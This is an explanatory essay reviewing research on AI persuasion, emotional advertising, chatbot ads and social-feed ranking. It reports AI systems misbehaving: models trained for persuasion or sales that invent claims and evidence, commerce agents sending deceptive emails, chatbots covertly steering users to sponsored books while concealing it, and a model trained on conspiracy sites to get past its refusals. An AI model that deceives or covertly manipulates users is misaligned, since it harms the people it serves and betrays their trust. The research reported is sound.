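| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misleading sales claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
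| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Figures not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Figures not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Figures not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou conclude that gains in competitive success come with losses in honesty and safety, but the abstract makes the effect sound larger than the paper's table does. The "188.6% more disinformation" in the abstract is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs the gain from one training run with the harm from another.

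Deception can't account for most of the gains either. Misleading sales pitches became more common by about a third of a percentage point, while the win rate rose by almost six points. Something else in the trained model's writing must have appealed to the audience. Of the harms the researchers measured, populist language is the closest to an emotional appeal. They detected it through charged phrases such as "fight for the people", and it increased in all eight training runs across two simulated audiences. The other harms increased less consistently. With the second audience, which the researchers described only by traits such as age and income, invented figures in election messages did not increase on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

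The researchers also asked real people to compare sales pitches. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56%), which closely matches the simulation. But only 38 people made those choices, and the significance test treats all 925 as independent, which overstates how certain the result is.

The closest follow-up, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger rise in deception. Small models acted as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey and were rewarded for raising a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which makes inventions easier to identify. Against a sceptical juror, training increased the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smallest model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Invented claims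 rose from about one per trial to more than six, although the models were told to be honest. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts in belief, so the models had honest ways to earn the reward, but it did not favour them over dishonest ones.

Models can also deceive in competitive settings without any such training. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents ran competing businesses and exchanged 2,583 emails. A classifier judged 12.6% of the emails deceptive or otherwise misaligned, although nobody had prompted the agents to behave this way. Most of the flagged emails contained false factual claims.

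Extra training may not always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political issues. They first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively, and then on examples of persuasive arguments. Finally, they trained it on pairs of arguments to favour whichever had changed earlier readers' minds more. Texts written after the first stage changed readers' attitudes by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.18 after the second, 0.19 after the third and 0.06 for a neutral text.

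Only the last stage resembles learning from results, and its small gain could easily be chance. However, the pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the second stage, so they may have added little new information. Dalmiere and colleagues also cite a study of political persuasion with 76,977 participants in which training, including selection by a reward model, mattered far more than model size.

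### What pushes back

Customers can leave, which gives a company a reason to look beyond clicks. Suppose the guilt-inducing reminder in the invented example makes 3% of users delete the app each month, compared with 1% for the plain one. The plain reminder would bring in more clicks per day only after about 20 months, so a two-week A/B test would still favour the guilt-inducing one. A company can include user retention in the objective, as Chai did. That helps if manipulated people leave, but lonely people who become dependent on a chatbot may return more often.

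Competition can also favour better behaviour. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten AI agents competed for karma, Reddit's measure of a post's popularity, by choosing what to post. The three agents that chose the fewest harmful posts took the top three places, and the two that chose the most came last, with at least a quarter of their posts removed. Nine of the ten would have earned more karma by replacing their harmful posts with harmless ones. Moderation penalised harmful posts in this contest, whereas the simulated markets of *Moloch's Bargain* penalised a false claim only if the audience disliked it.

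Reputational pressure works best against manipulation that many people can see. OpenAI reversed its flattering update within days, and has since committed to blocking releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look favourable. A chatbot that manipulated only 2% of its users would probably generate far fewer complaints. Model providers can also refuse to train models for certain tasks. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company rejected the election task but allowed the sales and social media ones.

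Developers can also change the objective by subtracting points for manipulation. When Wei and colleagues did this, the number of forbidden tactics per trial fell by more than half. The models also gained less persuasive power. The smallest improved by 27% over its starting point, compared with about 75% without the penalty. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model gave a better balance. Teaching the models to recognise invented evidence made them almost perfect at spotting it, but they still used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

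A penalty covers only what its designers decide to count. Wei and colleagues penalised false information, threats and attempts to make someone dependent, but classed time pressure and appeals to guilt, fear and anger as legitimate. Under those rules, the language app would lose points for inventing a sad tutor, but could still make its users feel guilty about lessons they had really missed.

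## Does emotional AI sell more?

Advertisers can test emotional predictions unusually well because they can compare them with sales. So far, software that reads viewers' faces seems to help somewhat in choosing between commercials, though perhaps no more than asking viewers what they thought. Chatbots instructed to promote a product have a much larger effect on what people choose, but there is little evidence that emotion is the reason.

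### Testing commercials on viewers' faces

Before broadcasting a commercial, a company often shows it to a test audience. In the traditional method, called copy testing, the company asks people whether they liked the ad, what they remember and whether they plan to buy the product. In the newer method, people watch at home with their webcams on, and facial coding software scores each frame for smiles, surprise and other expressions. The software measures the audience's combined response better than any one viewer's, and the company needs only the combined response.

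The industry was sceptical at first. In 2011 the Advertising Research Foundation, an industry association, concluded that such techniques were not yet "bona fide advertising science", MIT Technology Review reported.

*Behavioral cues help predict impact of advertising on future sales* (Szirtes, Orozco and colleagues, 2017) is one of the more favourable tests. Five of its six authors worked at Realeyes, which sells facial coding. The sales data came from Mars, the confectionery and pet food maker, which had compared purchases by people who saw each ad with purchases by people who did not. The researchers showed 147 of these ads to viewers in six countries, kept 12,262 usable viewing sessions, and trained a simple model to separate the ads that raised sales a lot from those that raised them little.

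Given a pair of ads, the model ranked the one that sold better higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse on kinds of ads it had not seen in training, with accuracy falling to 61% for confectionery ads and 53% for Russian ads.

The model used changes in smiling, surprise, disgust and head tilt over the last three or four seconds of an ad, compared with the rest of it. Ads that produced more "disgust" tended to sell more. This is hard to explain if viewers of sweet and pet food commercials really were disgusted, so the software may have been detecting some other expression. Szirtes and colleagues appear to have chosen these signals, and the focus on the closing seconds, partly by checking what best matched sales for the same 147 ads, which would make the 75% figure somewhat optimistic.

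They did not test whether their model works better than a survey, which an advertiser would want to know before paying for it. Affectiva and Mars had made that comparison earlier. According to Researchscape's *Do Emotions in Advertising Drive Sales*, Affectiva reported in a talk that facial coding identified an ad's likely effect on sales with 75% accuracy, compared with 69% for viewers' own ratings. Affectiva also says that adding facial coding to self-reports made them 8% better at distinguishing strong ads from weak ones.

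The published analyses of this work were less clear, according to Szirtes and colleagues' description of them. In one, facial expressions predicted ad performance better than surveys did only after the researchers discarded the average-performing half of the ads. In another, predictions across four product categories were close to random. They improved when the researchers removed one category, and combining facial expressions with surveys then worked best. Szirtes and colleagues worked for a competitor and had a reason to find fault, but when they applied similar measures to their own recordings, the results were also at or near chance.

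Predicting what people say they will buy seems to be easier, though a company can simply ask them. *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent*, an analysis of viewers' facial responses to ads, reports a score of 0.78 for predicting a change in stated purchase intent, compared with the 0.75 that Szirtes and colleagues reached for sales on the same scale. It also found that smiling alone was not enough, and that ads were more likely to be effective if the brand appeared just before viewers responded most positively.

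Asking people also predicts sales fairly well. *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures* (Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues, 2015) compared six methods of testing television ads, not including facial coding. It had estimates of advertising elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%, for 26 ads. The clearly positive estimates averaged 0.14, so 10% more advertising would raise sales by about 1.4%.

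Viewers' own answers were by far the best predictors of which ads had high elasticities. Heart rate, breathing and skin conductance, which marketers use as signs of arousal and attention, did not detectably improve on predictions based on those answers. Only fMRI brain scans did, mainly through activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. The fMRI result needs to be replicated because the study tested 17 measures on so few ads.

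Emotion may still matter to sales, because one survey question was how much people liked the ad, and liking is a feeling. The study suggests that people can report most of what is commercially useful in their reaction, and that sensors therefore add little.

Another study, which used individual viewers' purchase records, had more encouraging results for smiles and heart rate, but the ARF cautions in its summary that there is "no silver-bullet measure". According to New Neuromarketing's *Predicting Advertising Sales with Biometrics and 5 Best Practices*, the study found that humorous ads succeeded 61% of the time and other ads 39%. People can tell that an ad is meant to be funny without using a camera, although a camera might show whether the audience laughed.

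Buyers also struggle to know which supplier to believe. *How reliable are neuromarketers' measures of advertising effectiveness* (Varan, Lang and colleagues, 2015) analysed an ARF trial of competing companies' methods and found "no common truth among vendors".

Vendors' claims have meanwhile grown. Realeyes' *Prepare for Sales Lift* advertises an 18% rise in incremental sales from work with Mars in 19 markets. But the product behind that figure measures attention, and people can pay close attention to an ad without feeling much. Mars has also built its own testing tool, ACE. Larguinat (2023), who works for Mars, writes in *Mars' ACE* that the tool predicts sales far more effectively than traditional methods by analysing large sets of consumer behaviour data. His claim is about behavioural data in general, of which emotional reactions may be a small part.

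### Targeting personalities and moods

A test audience helps a company choose one ad for everybody. Online platforms can also choose who sees which ad, and when. Critics have long worried that platforms would target people at moments of weakness. In May 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which Facebook staff described how the company could detect when teenagers felt "insecure", "worthless" or in need of a confidence boost. Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It also said that the analysis relied on anonymous, aggregated data and had never been used to target ads.

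In 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate hearing that the company had shared such signals with advertisers. Meta, Facebook's parent company, rejected her account. Even if true, it shows only that Facebook thought moods would interest advertisers, not that an ad sells more when a teenager feels insecure.

The best-known evidence on psychological targeting concerns personality, which is more stable than mood. In 2017 the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues published three field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million Facebook users. They estimated personality from the pages people had liked. In one experiment they advertised a beauty retailer to women, with one ad for extraverts ("Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)") and another for introverts ("Beauty doesn't have to shout"). Women who saw the ad that matched their estimated personality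 were about 50% more likely to buy something than women who saw the other ad.

That is a large relative increase in a very small number. The beauty ads reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, roughly one for every 8,000 women. A retailer that pays for millions of ads might profit from a 50% improvement, but the matched ad left almost everyone's behaviour unchanged.

The size of the improvement is also in doubt because of how Facebook delivers ads. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's algorithm decides which members of it see the ad, favouring those it predicts will respond. Suppose the algorithm learns that the party-themed ad does well with women who often buy make-up. It will favour such women when showing that ad to extraverts, while the quieter ad goes to different women in the same audience. The two groups will then differ, and the party ad might do better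 because of who saw it.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised this objection in 2018. Matz and colleagues replied that the algorithm was very unlikely to explain their results, since each ad tended to do best with the audience it was written for. That pattern makes it less plausible that the algorithm alone produced the effect, but only an experiment that randomly assigns individuals to ads could show how much of the 50% difference came from matching ads to audiences.

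Writing a separate ad for each personality type used to be expensive, but LLMs have removed most of that cost. In 2024, Matz and other colleagues used short prompts to have ChatGPT write messages for particular personality traits, political views and moral values. Across studies with 1,788 people, the personalised messages were more persuasive than non-personalised ones. Much of this evidence consists of people's own reactions to the messages, such as how persuasive they found them, so it is weaker evidence about sales than the Facebook experiments are.

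Field data on AI-written ads come mainly from the platforms. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a model called AdLlama to write ad text, using a reward model that predicted clicks. They tested it for ten weeks with nearly 35,000 advertisers, who produced 640,000 versions of their ads. Ads from the group using AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than ads from a group using a model trained only to imitate good examples.

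The same training method made Meta's chatbot warmer when the reward was heart reactions, and here it produced a modest commercial gain. The study compared two AI systems, so it does not show that AI writes better ads than people. It also does not show why people clicked. AdLlama could have learned to stir up feelings, or it could just as easily have learned to put the discount in the first line.

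### Advertising inside chatbots

People tell chatbots in full sentences what they want and often how they feel, which offers advertisers something that Facebook likes do not. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since expanded the ads to other countries. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for users, ads may appear on the Free and Go plans but not on more expensive plans or on accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to under-18s. The ads are labelled and appear below ChatGPT's replies. They run on separate systems from the chat model, and OpenAI says that advertisers cannot influence the answers.

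ChatGPT's ad system considers the topic and intent of the current conversation when choosing ads. If a user has personalisation switched on, it can also use her past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories of her and the ads she has clicked or hidden. Users can switch personalisation off, but the system still uses the current conversation. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but never the chats.

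OpenAI does not list mood among these signals, and its rules keep ads away from conversations about mental health, personal health and politics. But a user can reveal her mood in a conversation about something else, for example by asking for a film to watch because she has had a horrible week. The published rules do not clearly exclude ads from such a conversation.

Learning from such remarks could also improve the system's results. According to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, the company selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", and advertisers can have their campaigns optimised for clicks or purchases. They can also supply "context hints" describing the conversations in which their product might be relevant. If people who mention a horrible week buy more ice cream, the system could learn this from purchases alone. OpenAI says that it does not optimise for time spent and puts users'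 trust ahead of revenue, which may limit how much it lets the system use such patterns.

Google and Microsoft started putting ads in their AI products earlier. According to Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots*, Google announced ads in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, in October 2024. Microsoft had already put ads in its Copilot chatbot and was planning a format based on the whole conversation instead of only the latest question. Google's guidance for advertisers describes matching ads to both the user's search and the content of the summary, but doesn't mention mood.

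In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's chats with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. The initial launch excluded the European Union and Britain. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use chats about topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to target ads. It described targeting ads by people's interests, but it did not list mood among the excluded topics.

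OpenAI and Meta say they keep ads separate from the chatbot's advice. If a company instead told its chatbot to favour a sponsor, many models would probably comply. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a study of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle instruction from the operator. That study measured what the models recommend, not whether people follow the advice.

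### The e-book experiment

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the most thorough test so far. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to each choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 well-regarded titles. The software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books it displayed, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

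One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other groups described what they wanted to a chatbot, which displayed five books at a time with the sponsored one first. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its instructions differed between groups:

- In the neutral version, it showed each book with its original catalogue description.
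- In the persuasive version, it wrote its own descriptions, with instructions to "strongly nudge" people towards sponsored books and never to reveal this.
- In the labelled version, it did the same, but participants received a warning beforehand and saw "Sponsored" next to the promoted books.
- In the subtle version, it had to persuade people without letting them notice any bias.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take one dollar instead. They then said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books. The last column of the table shows what share of the books each participant named were sponsored, averaged across all participants and counting those who noticed no bias as zero.

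| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book over $1 | Identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 33.1% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 30.3% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 37.6% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive, with labels | 55.5% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive, but subtle | 40.7% | 38.2% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Search placement barely raised that share, and replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no clear difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share by 34 percentage points. The comparison between the neutral and persuasive chatbots is the most informative, because the two shared a layout and differed only in behaviour. All five models had large effects, and Salvi and colleagues found no reliable differences between them.

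Most people did not notice the persuasive chatbot's bias. Only 22% of those who talked to it reported any bias, compared with 12% of those who used the search page. Those who did notice usually named the right books. With the subtle version, the share who noticed any bias fell to 15%, but much of the effect also disappeared because the chatbot had to give up some of its more obvious tactics.

The label seems to have had little effect, although the experiment doesn't rule out a useful one. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance, but after adjusting for the number of comparisons, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 4. Salvi and colleagues also tested the labelled and subtle versions about two weeks after the others, on newly recruited people, so these comparisons are slightly less reliable than those among the original three groups.

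Salvi and colleagues had predicted that people who used a chatbot would be more likely to keep their book than those who used the search page. With the persuasive chatbot, 37.6% kept their book, compared with 33.1% with search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change which book people choose, but not that it makes them want a book more. Changing the choice is enough for a sponsor competing with other publishers, but not for a shop that wants customers to spend more in total.

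Salvi and colleagues interpret the similar rates differently. They argue that if the chatbot had merely pushed people into a choice, they would have given the book up more readily for cash, so it must have created real conviction. This is plausible, but the test is weak. In every group, more than 60% of participants preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, so most had little conviction to begin with.

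The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone reconsider. Some people minded what the persuasive chatbot had done, but most who had wanted their book still did. In that group, 26 people, about one in six of those who had kept their book, gave it up, while five who had not kept theirs now did. With the search page, the overall change was too small to distinguish from chance.

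The stakes were low. Nobody paid for anything, the catalogue contained only popular books, and the sponsored title was one of five that the system had retrieved for the person's own request, so being steered towards it would do them little harm. People might resist more when choosing a mortgage, or they might rely on the chatbot more because they understand the subject less. The experiment also lasted only one session of around eleven minutes, so it cannot show what happens after someone has used the same shopping assistant for a year.

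### How much of the effect was emotional?

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbot's tactics into eleven types, six that promote a book and five that criticize one. Three LLMs labelled every book description, and a tactic counted only if all three agreed it was present. No type covers only emotional appeals, so the labels can't show what share of the persuasion was emotional.

The nearest type is "positive amplification", which covers emotional language but also superlatives and direct recommendations. "Deeply moving" counts, and so does "must-read". The persuasive chatbot used it almost constantly for sponsored books, 96 pp more often than for the others. It also used these tactics more often for sponsored books:

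- linking the book to the person's stated tastes (65 pp more often);
- making flattering claims about the book's reception that the catalogue could not confirm (43 pp);
- citing its popularity as a reason to read it (33 pp).

Outright false claims were rare, at 3 pp.

The chatbot was 55 percentage points more likely to include a warning or caveat, such as a remark that the pacing was slow, when describing competing books than when describing sponsored ones. It was also 42 percentage points more likely to describe competing books in a flat phrase that gave no reason to read them. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

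These two ways of neglecting the competing books were the tactics most strongly associated with sponsored choices. Other things being equal, a conversation was about 21 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice if the chatbot attached caveats to every competing book and to no sponsored one than if it treated them alike. Flat descriptions were associated with an increase of 19 points, and personalisation with an increase of 12. Positive amplification had no significant association with sponsored choices, and neither did a separate measure of how positive the descriptions' emotional tone was.

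This does not show that emotional language was useless. The chatbot used amplification in nearly every conversation, which left few conversations without it for comparison. The chatbot also chose its tactics during each conversation, so it may have used more caveats with people who were already easy to steer. The analysis covers only the three persuasive versions, so it helps explain why the subtle chatbot did worse than the open one, but it does not show how much each tactic contributed to the 34-percentage-point difference between the neutral chatbot and the persuasive one.

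The importance of caveats and flat descriptions suggests that a chatbot can steer people largely by controlling what they learn about each option. A simulated shopping test makes this more plausible. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), an AI shopping agent asked simulated customers about their preferences, and a second model then chose a product for them. After neutral questions, the second model chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases, the same 16 in which it was the best choice. When the agent instead asked a question targeted to favour the sponsor, the number rose to 28, and all 12 additional choices left the customer worse off. The test involved no human shoppers, but the one-sided question changed the choices without any appeal to emotion, since the model that made them had no feelings to appeal to.

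Wording can also matter when the facts stay the same. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes two randomised experiments with 529 people, in which an LLM explained recommended products and mentioned a verified fact about their sustainability. Stating the fact plainly had no effect on what people chose. When the LLM framed the same fact in terms of the good the choice would do, or what other people choose, the odds of a sustainable choice roughly doubled. If the chance of a sustainable choice would otherwise be 50%, doubling the odds raises it to about 67%.

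Here the presentation made the difference while the information stayed the same, which is closer to an emotional effect than anything in the e-book experiment. People may have enjoyed the thought of doing good, or wanted to fit in. However, telling people what others choose also gives them information, and the experiments varied the wording rather than directly varying how people felt.

The sellers in these experiments did not need to estimate anyone's mood before choosing what to say. A company could measure what such an estimate adds by randomly assigning customers to the same sales chatbot with or without it and comparing how much each group buys. Large retailers and AI companies already have the customers and software to do this, but they would have little commercial reason to publish the results.

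## How do films, music and social feeds use emotional prediction?

People often choose a film or a song because they want to feel something, so a company that predicts those feelings may be giving its customers what they came for. Social media feeds instead rank posts by what a person is likely to do, such as reply or keep watching, and people also reply to posts that infuriate them. Experiments show that changing a feed can change how angry people are while they scroll. Longer-lasting emotional effects are small or undetectable, although one feed shifted its users' political opinions.

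### The shape of a story

The novelist Kurt Vonnegut proposed that anyone could draw a story as a curve of good and bad fortune, and that popular stories share a few such curves. Andrew Reagan and colleagues tested this in 2016, in work that became a chapter of Reagan's thesis, *Towards a science of human stories* (2017). They took 1,327 works of fiction from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and divided each into segments. A dictionary of words rated from sad to happy gave every segment an average score, and plotting the scores in order produced the book's emotional arc. Three statistical methods for finding common patterns then supported the same six shapes:

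- rags to riches (a rise)
- tragedy (a fall)
- man in a hole (a fall, then a rise)
- Icarus (a rise, then a fall)
- Cinderella (rise, fall, rise)
- Oedipus (fall, rise, fall)

These are also the only shapes a curve can have if it changes direction at most twice. So the result may mainly mean that most novels have only a few large swings in mood once the small ones are smoothed out.

*A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies* (2018) reports that the most downloaded story arcs were Icarus, Oedipus and man in a hole. The first two end badly, which fits the idea that readers seek out sadness in fiction. But downloads also depend on fame and school reading lists, so a publisher couldn't conclude that a sad ending would sell more copies. The arcs also came from scoring the words on the page with a dictionary, not from measuring what readers felt. Language models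 are more sophisticated than dictionaries, but *SentimentArcs* (2021) found that the leading models of the time could still struggle to find narrative arcs.

*The Data Science of Hollywood* (2018) applied the method to films to test how much a film's success depends on its emotional journey. It also describes earlier work that identified which emotional arcs drew the most comments on short Vimeo videos. Comments are easy to count, but a high count doesn't necessarily mean that a video moved people, because they also comment on videos they hate.

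### Watching the audience

Disney's research laboratory measured viewers' reactions directly by filming their faces. *Factorized Variational Autoencoders for Modeling Audience Reactions to Movies* (Deng, Navarathna and colleagues, 2017) describes a 400-seat cinema fitted with four infrared cameras, which can film faces in the dark. The researchers recorded more than 150 screenings of nine films, including *Inside Out*, *Zootopia* and *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*, and collected over 16 million images of faces. Software reduced each face to the positions of 68 points, such as the corners of the mouth.

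Their model assumes that an audience has a limited number of typical reactions. It gives each viewer *i* a list of numbers, *U*ᵢ, for how strongly she shows each reaction, and each moment *t* of the film a list, *V*ₜ, for how strongly it brings each one out. Multiplying the lists item by item gives a compact description of her face at that moment:

*z*ᵢₜ ≈ *U*ᵢ × *V*ₜ

A neural network then turns *z* into the positions of the 68 points. Suppose one typical reaction is a broad laugh, and a pratfall scores 3 on it. A viewer who scores 2 gets 3 × 2 = 6, and a viewer who scores 0.5 gets 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the model predicts a much bigger laugh from the first viewer.

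After observing a viewer for the first 5% of a film, or about five minutes of *Zootopia*, the model could reconstruct her facial movements for the rest of the film more accurately than conventional methods could with all the data. It had learned from other viewers' reactions to each moment of the same film, so it could not forecast reactions to a script or to a film that nobody had seen. It also predicted facial movements rather than feelings, though that may be enough for a director who only wants to know whether the audience laughed.

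### Choosing a poster, a song or a clip

Streaming services usually predict behaviour instead of reading faces. In 2017 Netflix's engineers described how the company chose the picture each subscriber saw for a title, using contextual bandits, algorithms that learn from what people go on to watch. In their example, the picture for *Good Will Hunting* might show the couple to someone who watches romances and Robin Williams to someone who watches comedies, suggesting a different feeling to each.

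Music services also describe songs in emotional terms. Spotify has given songs a "valence" score for how positive they sound, but the score doesn't measure how the listener feels. In 2021 Spotify received a patent on inferring a person's emotional state from speech and background noise, then told critics that it had never used the technology and had no plans to. The patent is poor evidence of how Spotify's recommendations work. Since 2024 Spotify has also let some listeners type a playlist request that can include a mood, which is simpler than inferring the mood.

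AI-generated video lets platforms create new clips as well as choose among existing ones. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025, it said it was not optimising the feed for time spent and would periodically ask users about their wellbeing. This statement of intent does not show how the feed affected users. Published ranking code is stronger evidence of how a feed works, and X, formerly Twitter, has released a lot of it.

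### How a feed ranks posts

A feed may have thousands of posts to choose from each time someone opens the app. For each post, a model predicts the probability *p* that this person will take each of several actions, such as liking or replying. The system multiplies each probability by a weight *w*, which the company sets, and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

X published the weights for its "For You" feed in August 2026, as Slashdot reported in *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders can't confirm that X runs exactly this code. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's guide to the code, the model makes about sixty predictions per post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and a report to moderators −234. Each weight applies to the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, so the popular claim that one report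 cancels 468 likes is wrong. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a large weight to affect the score.

The table applies these three weights to two posts about a new tax, using invented probabilities. One post explains who will pay the tax, and the other calls its supporters thieves.

| Action | Weight | Informative post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% → 0.050 | 4% → 0.020 |
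| Reply | 5 | 0.5% → 0.025 | 4% → 0.200 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% → −0.002 | 0.02% → −0.047 |
| **Score** | | **0.073** | **0.173** |

The viewer is more than twice as likely to like the informative post as the angry one, and twenty times as likely to report the angry one as the informative one. The formula doesn't measure anger, but it still ranks the angry post higher because she is likely to argue with it. The angry post would rank lower only if the predicted chance of her reporting it were above about one in 1,600.

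Replies had an even larger advantage in 2023. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an analysis by a New York University research centre, describes a formula from that year in which a reply was worth 27 retweets. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that angry replies had been causing people to see more of the content that provoked them. He said that X had since boosted predicted replies to friends' posts and that this had reduced "ragebait" by an order of magnitude, but he did not explain how X measured the reduction.

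The published code adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts by people who follow each other, and multiplies scores for strangers' posts by 0.75. If a friend wrote the informative post and a stranger wrote the angry one, the informative post would win by 0.148 to 0.130. If a friend wrote the angry post, it would score 0.773, so these adjustments also favour friends who start arguments.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported from internal documents that, from 2017, Facebook's algorithm treated emoji reactions, including "angry", as five times as valuable as likes. Reason (2021), a libertarian magazine, objected that "love" received extra weight too, and that people used it about 26 times as often as "angry" (11 billion clicks a week against 429 million), so most of the extra weight would have gone to posts people marked "love". Facebook later reduced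 the weight of "angry" to zero, with no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. If so, the company had not needed to reward anger to keep people using the site.

### Do feeds change how people feel?

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to study "emotional contagion" (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). Some people saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

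When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in what people wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects, of similar size. Participants who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so the largest effect amounts to roughly one fewer positive word per person every five weeks. This change may not reflect a change in feeling, since someone whose friends sound gloomy might hold back good news out of tact. Hiding positive posts more clearly reduced how much people wrote, by about 3%.

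The experiment became notorious because Facebook had not asked these people whether they wanted to take part. The paper argued that they had given informed consent by accepting the site's data policy when they signed up. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, had decided that its ethics rules for research on people did not apply, because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Inder Verma, stood by publication and noted that a private company did not have to follow the US government's research rules. But he was concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out. Facebook constantly tested its ranking algorithm, so the same objection applies to tests it never published.

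Later, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied the real Twitter feeds of 806 American volunteers. It compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each person with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed (the chronological feed). Participants rated every tweet in a random order. The study reports differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings varied in the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium.

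The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD for political tweets. Readers also felt angrier, by 0.27 SD overall and 0.37 SD for political tweets. They felt slightly happier too (0.12 SD), so the algorithm was choosing more emotional tweets in general, though anger increased most. Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet separately, so the study measured readers' immediate reactions, not how they felt the next day.

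*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) measured both in an experiment on 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. A browser extension used an LLM to identify political posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or contempt for democratic norms. For a week, it moved these posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds. Brief surveys appeared among the posts.

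When people saw fewer hostile posts, their anger while scrolling fell by 5.1 points out of 100 and their sadness by 3.7. When they saw more, anger rose by 5.1 points and sadness by 4.4. The day after the experiment, the researchers found no significant difference in how often people remembered feeling these emotions on social media. But feelings towards the other party were still about 2 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale among people who had seen fewer hostile posts, and 2.5 degrees colder among those who had seen more. Participants had agreed to take part, but about three-quarters noticed no effect on their experience of X.

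This is some of the best evidence that a feed can change emotions, but it doesn't show that emotion caused the change in political feeling. A post calling the other party's voters traitors makes readers angry and also makes a claim about what those voters are like, so moving it down the feed removes both the source of anger and the claim.

The changes had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. In these feeds, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. The angry post in the worked example is therefore possible under X's weights but not typical of political posts.

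### Longer experiments

In a field experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged with X, by 0.14 standard deviations, and more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12. For example, 41% of them held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their hostility towards the other party and their wellbeing did not detectably change.

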